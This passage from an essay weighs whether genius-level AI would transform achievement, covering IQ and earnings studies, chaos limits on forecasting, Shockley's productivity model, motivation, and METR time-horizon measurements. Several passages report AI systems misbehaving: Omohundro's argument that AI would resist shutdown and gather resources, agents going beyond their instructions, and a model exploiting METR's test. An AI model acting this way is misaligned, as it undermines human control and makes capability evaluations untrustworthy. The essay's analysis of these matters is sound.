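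The small gap between the idiot and Einstein is also weaker evidence than it seems about intelligence above the human range. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. The slow cars look almost identical to the fast ones because somebody has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. Similarly, harmful mutations might explain much of the variation in human intelligence. Grace was arguing against the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range, but the point also applies above it. If the idiot is a damaged Einstein, the gap between them shows how badly the human design can go wrong, and we can't infer from it how much a better design would add.

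### What chimpanzees show

The only large jump in intelligence we can study is the one from apes to humans. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) points out that we share almost all our genes with chimpanzees and had a common ancestor with them about five million years ago, yet about as many humans are now born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees alive. He also discusses the Neanderthals, whose brains were 10% larger than ours but whose technology, by his account, barely changed for 100,000 years, though he warns that some of his information about them was out of date. Hall concludes that our ancestors crossed a threshold and acquired a general ability to learn, which no amount of extra speed would give a chimpanzee.

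This is awkward for anyone who says that minds differ only in speed, so Hall and Deutsch have to argue that the threshold is the last one. Yudkowsky thinks that a modest change to an ape's brain had enormous effects, and that another might too. One jump isn't enough evidence to decide between them. Hall also suggests that the average person may fall just short of his threshold, and wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He repeats the common view that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. If so, speed doesn't explain all the differences between humans either.

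The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the gap differently, arguing that human success comes mostly from culture that accumulates. People copy skills that no individual could have invented, improve them a little, and pass them on. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often starved where the local people lived well, though their brains were no worse. On his account, the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern physicist mostly reflects what thousands of generations of people have learned.

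Economic history supports him, because growth sped up about sixty-fold when industry arrived, and nobody thinks brains improved as much. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra. The brain had to change enough to absorb culture before culture could produce the remaining gains.

If Henrich is mostly right, the next jump might come from copying knowledge more effectively rather than from greater intelligence. Genius-level AI could pass on whatever it learned to similar systems as a file, without becoming any cleverer.

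### If the centuries are not available

If the AIs ran at ten thousand times human speed, replaying one year of their history in Aaronson's slow motion would take us ten thousand years. It would be little help to someone who had only days to decide whether to approve one of their plans that distant descendants could work out the reasons for it.

Simulating a mind by hand would be extremely slow, and the person doing it might not understand the result. By the rule of thumb for language models, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 6,000 years for that token. Several people in the discussion of Deutsch's book argue that carrying out the steps of a thought is different from understanding it. One of them says that his kindergarten self could have learned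 the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without any idea why he was doing them.

One of Deutsch's defenders replied that Deutsch was talking about explanation, not merely computation. That is fair, but his argument then loses the support of the theorem that computers can simulate one another. No comparable theorem shows that people can understand everything, and if there were an idea that no human could have, no human could give it as an example.

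Patel pressed Deutsch on existing differences between people. In one survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could learn quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Apart from cases of brain damage, he thinks the obstacle is software, meaning the ideas and habits a person has picked up, and that people could change it if they wanted to enough. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families still get very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch answered that some unknown feature of how adults treat them might explain this. This explanation seems strained to me. But even if Deutsch is right, a person who could understand something in principle might die before managing it, and an AI might start with much better software than any person has.

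A large enough difference in speed can also look like a difference in kind. Vinge observed that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can, by imagining what would happen. Natural selection would never have put an animal on the Moon, even though by Hall's reasoning we could describe human history as evolution at a faster pace.

### Games, weather and design

How much a better mind would add also depends on the problem. In some games, skill has a low ceiling. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no superintelligence can beat them. Perfect play in checkers also leads to a draw. The ceiling is much higher in chess, where programs that still don't play perfectly beat every human champion.

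In chaotic systems the limit comes from measurement. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Suppose it hits a disk of radius *R* at a distance *b* from the centre line, so that *b* = *R* sin θ. A small error *db* in its position gives an error of *db*/(*R* cos θ) in the angle of impact, and the bounce doubles this. After the ball has travelled a distance *L* to the next disk, its position is off by at least

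$$\frac{2L}{R}\,db$$

For disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least five-fold with every bounce. Once it reaches 2 cm, we can't say whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. If the initial error is δ, this happens after at most

$$N=\frac{\ln(R/\delta)}{\ln(2L/R)}$$

bounces.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
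| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousand-fold improvement in precision adds a little over four bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further than the last row, so twelve bounces is about the limit for any mind.

Weather may be even harder to predict than pinball. Each extra digit of precision extends a pinball prediction by the same number of bounces, but in the atmosphere small errors grow faster than large ones, so each extra digit extends the forecast by less than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days to the forecast, the second added two and a half, and so on, halving each time. Infinitely many improvements would then add only ten days in total. These diminishing gains are why meteorologists speak of a fixed limit to forecasting, usually put at about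 two weeks.

AI has recently made that limit look less secure. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, to fit the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the best forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. But this was done in hindsight, by fitting the forecasts to 32 days of known weather. When they put the improved starting conditions into a different model, errors fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's faults. Some of the improvement was probably real, because forecasts fitted to only 14 days kept an advantage until nearly day 30. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in advance.

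*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI models can give a misleading impression of the forecasting limit. The models learn from data that leave out small, fast processes, so they lack the explosive growth of tiny errors seen in detailed physical simulations. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only two days, but its small errors grew quickly, more like those in the real atmosphere.

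Still, the AI models beat the best physical simulations on many measures and need far less computing, so a better method did what more speed hadn't. Their success is also a reason to be wary of confident claims about limits. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records, but these models learned from about 40 years.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaos brings diminishing returns to intelligence, though a clever mind can still predict averages and frequencies. The reply *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would show that humans can't achieve much either. A LessWrong commenter on the first piece adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Heninger's own account of pinball fits this, since professional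 players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps they can rely on.

Better thinking should matter most in design. A machine that involves *n* yes-or-no choices has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible versions, so searching a million times faster lets you cover only about 20 more choices. A good idea can help much more than extra speed. Suppose you want to find one name in an alphabetical list of a billion. If you read from the top, you will look at 500 million names on average. If you instead check the middle name, discard the wrong half and repeat, you need only about 30 looks, which is easily faster than reading from the top at a million times the speed.

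Humans thought of that trick, and fast geniuses would think of many more. To show that a smarter mind could do better, we would need a useful design that it could reach but fast geniuses couldn't in any reasonable time. I don't know of a convincing example, and it is hard to see how we would recognise one. The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, because readers can fail to follow a proof simply because it is long and badly written.

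### Would specialists win?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, rejected the idea that intelligence is a single general ability that machines could have more of. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and he thought AI would too. Computers took over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and each improved enormously without producing a general mind. Even if somebody built a general mind, he argued, specialised machines would easily outcompete it.

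This forecast has held up poorly for a lot of intellectual work. Nobody built GPT-6 Astra specifically for number theory or theoretical physics, yet it has solved hard problems in both. General training turned out to help with many special tasks at once. The forecast holds up better in other areas. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used only forecasts the weather, and it has just 36.7 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. General models also rely on specialized programs, such as Lean for checking proofs, and they can use these programs without outperforming them.

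Szabo's deeper objection is that human intelligence isn't general either, since many animals and machines do things that our minds can't. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's single line, and for any attempt to say exactly how far one mind is above another. It weakens the genius-level argument less, because that argument only requires AI to match the best people at most intellectual work, not to be good at everything.

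## How much of human achievement intelligence explains

Suppose AI does match the best people at most intellectual work. Premise 3 is that either a shortage of such minds is the main limit on achievement, or the other factors come with them. An obvious objection is that almost everyone knows someone brilliant who has never achieved much.

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk by the software developer Maciej Cegłowski, describes a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met, and who did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski used the example to challenge the assumption that any intelligent machine would want to improve itself. It is equally a problem for premise 3, because a million copies of the roommate would presumably achieve little.

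In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) complains that clever people overestimate the importance of cleverness. He points to the sad or unimpressive lives of many people with record IQs, and warns that being twice as smart may not make someone twice as successful. He also finds it suspicious that the people who believe most strongly in general machine intelligence tend to think they are the smartest people around.

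That suspicion may be fair, but it is poor evidence about machines. Cegłowski made a similar complaint, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered it in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but that was a poor reason to bet against the Wright brothers, who succeeded. The record IQs are also weak evidence, because people who are famous for a test score usually aren't famous for anything else. IQ scores only rank people against the rest of the population, so "twice as smart" has no clear meaning. The genius-level argument relies instead on "twice as many" and "twice as fast", which do have clear meanings.

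To find out how often brilliance comes to nothing, researchers have to test people first and look at their achievements afterwards.

### Jobs and pay

Psychologists have long compared the test scores of employees with their supervisors' ratings of their work. The correlation is positive, but its size is hard to pin down because employers can only rate the people they hire. If a company hires the applicants with the best scores, its employees will be more alike in ability than the applicants were, and the correlation among them will be too low. The standard correction is

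$$r_c=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. To take invented figures, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores vary one and a half times as much. Ability then accounts for 13% of the variance in ratings instead of 6%.

In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues argued that earlier reviews had used this correction too freely. Many of the underlying studies had tested existing employees who hadn't been selected by their scores, so the correction should have been small or zero. Sackett's team considerably lowered the estimate of how well cognitive tests predict job performance, and ranked structured interviews as better predictors. Intelligence still predicts how well people do ordinary jobs, but less well than psychologists had thought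 for decades.

Evidence from ordinary jobs may not tell us much about the most successful people. Sweden used to test nearly all its young men before military service, and *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of 59,000 of them with their later success. Better-paid men had higher scores overall, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A release from Linköping University (2023) reports that among doctors, judges, professors and other prestigious professions, differences in prestige were unrelated to ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol had expected a plateau because they thought family background and early advantages matter most at the top, and the University of Amsterdam (2023)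 quotes the view that luck probably plays a major role.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Marko Terviö (2023) repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts. The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth the Swedish curve goes flat while the Finnish one gets steeper. Of the Finnish men in the top 1% of earners, 29% had achieved the highest of the test's nine grades. Terviö wondered whether the two countries treat business income differently, or whether Sweden's future high earners hadn't tried very hard on the test, but he ultimately called the difference a mystery.

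He and two colleagues later added Norway, with data on over 350,000 men in each country. The Norwegian curve also steepens at the top, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle of the earnings range.

The shape of the curve differs among the three countries, but the best-paid men have roughly the same average intelligence in each. About one man in six scores above that average, so it is far below genius level. Some Finns and Norwegians with high scores earn very little, as Cegłowski's roommate presumably did, but almost no men with the lowest scores are among the top earners. Intelligence therefore seems to be more a requirement for high pay than a guarantee of it.

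Other traits matter about as much as intelligence. Finnish conscripts also answer 218 yes-or-no questions about traits like self-confidence and the wish to lead, and Terviö found that these scores rise with earnings in nearly the same way as the cognitive scores. Izadi and Tuhkuri report in *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) that cognitive ability and conscientiousness both lead to more education and high-paying jobs, whereas extraverts tend to get less education and more work experience.

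Pay is a doubtful measure of achievement, however. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm used Swedish data on ability to examine why wages in finance had risen so much. Talent in the industry had not improved, on average or at the top, and the study concludes that finance workers were paid increasingly more than their skills could explain.

Studies of who wins a fixed number of prizes, such as top jobs, can't measure how much a larger supply of intelligence would add. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the chief executives of large Swedish companies had scored well above average on tests they took as conscripts, but that plenty of men with equally good scores never got such a job. Sweden has too few large companies for most of them to have run one. If every Swede became cleverer overnight, the number of chief executives would stay the same, though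 the companies might be much better run.

### Inventions and discoveries

Ability has a stronger effect on patents and scientific papers, which are closer to what the genius-level argument is about. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that matched Finnish test scores with patent records. About 7% of the men with the highest score for visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

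Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* describes the widespread belief that beyond a certain point, usually put at an IQ of 120, more intelligence doesn't lead to more achievement. If this were true, each copy of a genius-level AI would be no more useful than a bright graduate.

Supporters of a threshold often cite Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist who began following a large group of Californian schoolchildren with very high IQs in the 1920s. Many of them did well in life, but none won a Nobel Prize, while two boys whose scores had been too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won one. Nobel Prizes are too rare for this to prove much. Suppose that one child in a million grows up to win one, and that a very high IQ makes this a hundred times more likely. A group of a thousand such children would still have only about a one in ten chance of including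 a winner. Terman's results show that a high IQ doesn't guarantee greatness, but they can't show that it makes no difference.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) set out four conditions for a fair test. The ability test has to be hard enough to separate the very able from the extremely able, the achievements measured have to be rare enough to do the same, the sample has to be large, and researchers have to wait decades for the results. The top 1% spans IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range, but nearly everyone in it gets close to full marks on an ordinary school test.

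The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this problem by giving 12-year-olds the SAT, an exam designed for students about to enter university. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 participants from the top 1% for more than 25 years. The higher their maths score had been by age 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so the scores weren't just predicting who would get into graduate school.

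*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) concluded from this and related work that the threshold doesn't exist. It also found that the balance between a person's mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities matters, as do their interests and the kind of life they want. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021), a review, also found little consistent evidence for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one had small samples, and they placed it at different levels.

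The study's most extreme group scored in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 142 of them, or 44%, had doctoral degrees, compared with 2% of the general population (Vanderbilt University, 2014). 15% held a patent, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016).

These figures are remarkable for a test that children take at 12, but 85% of the group had no patent. Many of those without one had used their talent in law, medicine or business. AI differs from people in this respect, because the owner of a million copies can set every one of them to work on science.

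Another comparison suggests that ability can make up for a late start in a field. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 children who had scored in the top one in 10,000 on a test with 586 graduate students at the best American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. The graduate students had already spent years proving their commitment to science, while the researchers knew only the children's test scores. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful.

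This evidence is all observational. Children who do well on the SAT at 12 also get more encouragement and better teaching, and special opportunities seem to help them. But nobody has yet found a level of ability beyond which more ability no longer benefits science.

### Shockley's eight factors

After missing the cut for Terman's study, Shockley helped to invent the transistor, and in 1957 he turned to the question of why some scientists publish so much more than others. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he suggested that writing a paper takes about eight separate abilities:

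1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing it up adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes that the journal wants

If each ability multiplies the effect of the others, a scientist's output is

$$Y = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_8$$

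Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps will publish 1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 26 times as much. Modest differences in ability can therefore produce huge differences in output. The model also explains the roommate, because someone who never submits a paper scores zero on the seventh step, which makes the whole product zero.

This model can support either side of the debate. Critics of the genius-level argument might point out that output could be poor even if six or seven of the eight factors were excellent. But because the factors are multiplied, a machine with the determination and tact of an average scientist, but a hundred times better at thinking of good problems, would produce a hundred times as much. Intelligence plainly helps with more than one factor, and a machine ten times better at each of the first four would produce 10,000 times as much.

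That figure is not credible, because most of the steps have a maximum. For example, a scientist who already recognises 80% of worthwhile results can improve only to 100%, which raises output by a quarter. In general, improving a step that succeeds with probability *p* can raise output by at most a factor of 1/*p*.

Output may also be limited by whichever factor is scarcest. Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 50 experiments a year but have the equipment to run only ten. If they become a hundred times better at thinking of experiments, they will have 5,000 ideas a year and still run only ten.

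| How the eight factors combine | Output after one factor becomes 100 times better |
|---|---|
| They multiply, with no maximum | 100 times as much |
| They multiply, but each is a probability that starts at 50% | twice as much |
| The weakest sets the output, and all start equal | the same |

The objection to premise 3 holds only if something like the second or third row is true. Achievement takes many things besides intelligence in the first row too, so that fact alone doesn't support the objection.

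Even the second row allows a wider range of gains than it seems to. If four of the steps depend on intelligence and an average scientist succeeds at each half the time, perfecting all four would raise output 16-fold. If the average scientist succeeds 80% of the time, the gain is only 2.4-fold. Genius-level AI wouldn't be perfect either, since by definition it only equals the best people, so its advantage per attempt depends on how far average scientists fall short of great ones. The gap is probably largest in choosing problems. Most scientists plausibly recognise most of their good results, but it is much less likely that most of them work on the best problem available.

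These limits also apply only to a single attempt, and a million copies can make a million times as many attempts. The third row therefore matters most, because it covers the case in which every attempt uses up something scarce. Even there, better thinking might help a little. A laboratory that can choose its ten experiments from 5,000 ideas should choose better than one that has only 50, provided somebody can tell good ideas from bad ones before trying them. Real laboratories and economies fall somewhere between the rows.

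### What a weak correlation can hide

Critics could argue that existing data already show intelligence explains little of human achievement. Wai and Brown report that across the general population, cognitive ability has a correlation of only 0.16 with creative achievement, or 0.19 with achievement in science. Squaring these correlations suggests that ability accounts for about 3% or 4% of the differences in achievement between people. Most of the studies relied on the same self-report questionnaire, so the true correlations are probably higher, but nobody thinks they are close to 1.

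Shockley's model shows why a correlation like this doesn't settle the matter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln Y = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \cdots + \ln x_8$$

If the eight terms are independent and vary equally from person to person, each accounts for an eighth of the variance in ln *Y*, and its correlation with ln *Y* is 1/√8, or about 0.35. If one term has half the standard deviation of the others, its correlation drops to 0.19, but multiplying the corresponding factor by 100 still multiplies output by 100.

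The correlation is low in this example because people don't differ much in that factor compared with the other seven. We can't infer from it what would happen if somebody supplied far more of that factor. The correlation between having electricity and making discoveries must be close to zero among university laboratories, because they all have electricity.

So the evidence on individuals doesn't show whether premise 3 is true. It does rule out the simplest version of the objection, that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, at least for science. To take the objection further, critics have to name the factor that has a maximum or is in short supply.

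### Does the human range matter?

Advocates of superintelligence also have reason to distrust these correlations because they come entirely from humans. Among professional footballers, running speed probably has only a weak connection with goals, because all of them are fast and scoring takes many other skills. A player who could run at 100 kilometres an hour might still score far more often than the rest. A reader commenting in The Argument, an online magazine, applies this reasoning to minds. Like Yudkowsky with his redrawn scale, the reader thinks the gaps between people are too small to show what a large gap would do.

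This reply works well for a machine far cleverer than anyone alive, but it helps the genius-level argument much less, because that argument assumes that no copy goes beyond the human range. The studies of gifted children therefore apply fairly directly to each copy. If human experience is a guide, a single copy would be far more likely than an average person to make a discovery, but would still have a good chance of never making an important one.

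The number of AI copies and their speed would go beyond human experience. Psychologists have never seen a field of science gain a million first-rate minds in a year. Studies that compare one person with another therefore can't show whether the millionth would add as much as the first, or whether they would all be held up by a shortage of laboratory equipment.

### Persistence and charm also come from the brain

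Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that charisma comes from the brain, in reply to people who say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence. Persuading people, reading their moods and sticking to a plan are all things that brains do, so a machine that could do everything a human brain does would do them too.

This is correct, but only for the broad sense of intelligence. In that sense Cegłowski's roommate wasn't very intelligent, even if he seemed so in conversation. If a machine is intelligent only in the narrow sense, we can't assume that it has charm or persistence just because human brains produce them, since human brains also produce jealousy and a fear of snakes.

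Yudkowsky himself relies on the narrow sense in another essay, *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008). He argues that Einstein would have been one more forgotten genius if he had picked a less important problem, approached it from the wrong angle, given up after a few years, or let someone else solve it first. He says geniuses are not that rare, and he suspects that most of those who never become Einsteins fail to choose an important problem or to keep at it for years, rather than lacking brilliance.

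A reader replied that Einstein himself may have been the reason none of those things went wrong, since perhaps he was clever enough to pick the right problem and see the value of persisting. This is probably partly right about the choice of problem, which takes judgement about what is important and what might be solvable. It is less convincing for persistence, because many people understand that they ought to keep working and don't.

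In humans, the two kinds of ability go together to some extent. Terviö found a correlation of 0.41 between the Finnish conscripts' cognitive scores and their personality test scores, so a very clever conscript would usually be somewhat above average in drive and confidence too, though there would be many exceptions. But evolution and upbringing shaped both sets of traits in the same people, and AI developers train machines differently. They might find persistence easier or harder to produce than brilliance, and we can't tell which from the Finnish figure.

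A machine with all of Einstein's traits would still lack some of what Einstein had. Yudkowsky's own list includes the possibility that somebody else had solved the problem first, which didn't depend on Einstein's brain. The reply about the kidneys covers persistence and charm because they come from the brain, but it can't cover luck, equipment or the time an experiment takes.

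## Motivation: whether a capable machine also has drive

To achieve something, a machine has to start work, persist when it runs into trouble, and choose something worth doing. Clever people can fail at any of these. Cegłowski's brilliant roommate never started anything. Others start one project after another and drop each when it gets hard, and some work for decades on questions that nobody needed answered. A machine could fail in one of these ways and not the others, though people tend to blame all three on poor motivation.

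### Drive in people

Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed and tested several dozen leading American scientists for her book *The Making of a Scientist*. They differed a lot in upbringing and personality, but almost all of them spent evenings, weekends and holidays on their work, mostly because there was little they would rather do. But Roe chose people who had already succeeded, so her study doesn't measure how many equally devoted scientists failed.

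Angela Duckworth of the University of Pennsylvania later made persistence famous under the name "grit". According to the public broadcaster KPBS (2016), her main claim is that success depends crucially on being able to pick a goal and stick with it. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2016) pooled data from 88 samples covering 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance but very strongly with conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had measured for decades.

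Such a large overlap leaves grit with little to add. Suppose, with invented figures, that grit and conscientiousness each have a correlation of 0.2 with performance and 0.8 with each other. Conscientiousness alone then accounts for 4% of the variance in performance. Adding grit to the prediction raises this by only

$$\frac{(0.2-0.8\times 0.2)^2}{1-0.8^2}\approx 0.004$$

or less than half a percentage point. The grit questionnaire also mixes sustained effort with keeping the same interests over time, and effort seems to be the useful part. Iowa State University (2016), where Credé works, reports that perseverance predicted high school grades better than the whole grit score did.

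Persistence could still be essential. Nearly everyone in these studies had enough of it to get through an ordinary school day, so the studies can't show what happens to someone who has almost none. A machine might have that little, and give up after ten minutes or never start.

### Marvin and the fixed point

MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), an essay by a brain engineer, objects to the singularity on the grounds that a very intelligent machine might lack drive. Achievement takes dogged pursuit of a goal, sometimes to the point of delusion, and the essayist points out that such persistence can conflict with intelligence. Science fiction usually gives its machines fierce ambitions, but the essayist finds it just as plausible that they would resemble Marvin, the superintelligent robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who mostly sits around and complains.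 A very advanced mind might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing an even smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead.

Extra intelligence could even lead a machine to achieve less. A mind that sees more possibilities has more to compare and more to distract it, but can still act on only a few. It may also invent ways to satisfy its motives without achieving anything, as people do with drugs.

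The essayist therefore wants engineers to build in "motivation amplification", so that drive survives as intelligence grows. Without it, Good's feedback loop might settle at a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself. A toy model shows how. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and a fully motivated generation doubles the capability of its successor. If drive never fades, ten generations multiply capability by 1,024. If drive halves each time, the gains shrink, and even infinitely many generations give only

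$$2\times 1.5\times 1.25\times 1.125\times\cdots\approx 4.8$$

times the original capability. After that, nothing changes.

This is a problem mainly for self-improvement, which depends on each machine passing its drive on to a cleverer successor. The genius-level argument requires only that machines work hard on whatever people give them.

### Giving a machine a goal

One reply is that people can assign the goal. A language model does nothing until somebody sends it a request, and then it starts immediately. It doesn't have to find the request meaningful given that the sun will eventually die. It also needs no sleep, salary or credit for its discoveries, and Hall deliberately left egos out of the epihuman AI he imagined. A company could therefore assign a thousand copies to a dull problem that no ambitious scientist would build a career on.

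But being willing to start doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep going. To argue that it will, advocates can cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the AI pursuing it switches off, runs out of resources or ends up with a different goal. An AI that picks whichever actions make its goal most likely to be achieved therefore has a reason to keep running, gather resources and protect its goal, even if nobody asked it to. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the whole Earth into computers to help it.

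Omohundro meant this as a warning, but it also answers the essay. A machine with a demanding goal would have good reasons not to spend the rest of time playing video games, and the other Marvin's trouble was that he had no such goal.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, dismisses the argument. The argument depends on the AI choosing its actions by how much they help the goal, and a model that has learned to imitate people and please its graders may not work like that. The goal also has to be hard to satisfy, because an AI whose only goal is to hand in something that looks finished has no reason to continue once it has done so.

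Some AI agents have pursued tasks well beyond their instructions. That shows a kind of drive, but a useful scientist must also stay on course through long and difficult work.

### How long AI stays on course

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and carry out many steps without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, observes that agents often have the skill for each step but struggle to string long sequences together. METR therefore rates agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate.

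METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

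$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β says how quickly the agent's performance falls off.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

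The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated many of the older models. But the trend is far too strong for these changes to explain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they have grown faster since then.

METR stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is still relevant to persistence because METR excludes tasks that anyone could easily split into independent pieces. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

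Horizons shrink quickly when the agent has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours for 50% reliability and four hours for 80%. That fourfold difference means that β is 1 in the formula. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would be 90% reliable on tasks of up to about an hour and three quarters, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is only rough, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. A low success rate matters less in mathematics, where a program like Lean can reject the failures, than in fields where a person has to spot them.

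Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least trustworthy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR has few very long tasks, and it has had to guess how long a person would take on many of them. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond most of the data. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

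When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to exploit the test instead of doing the task. Such cheating is close to the addiction that worries the essayist, since the model had found a substitute for the achievement the score was supposed to measure.

Agents may also be less capable at work than their horizons on METR's tidy tasks suggest. Using data from Google and OpenAI, Naam estimates that Google's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas a company's own experts know the code and finish much sooner. But real work is also messier, and METR found that agents do worse on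 messy tasks.

In November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

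### Six days on an open question

METR's older tasks have clear criteria for success, so an agent never has to decide what would count as a good result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used tasks without such criteria. They were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted from the kind a model can handle.

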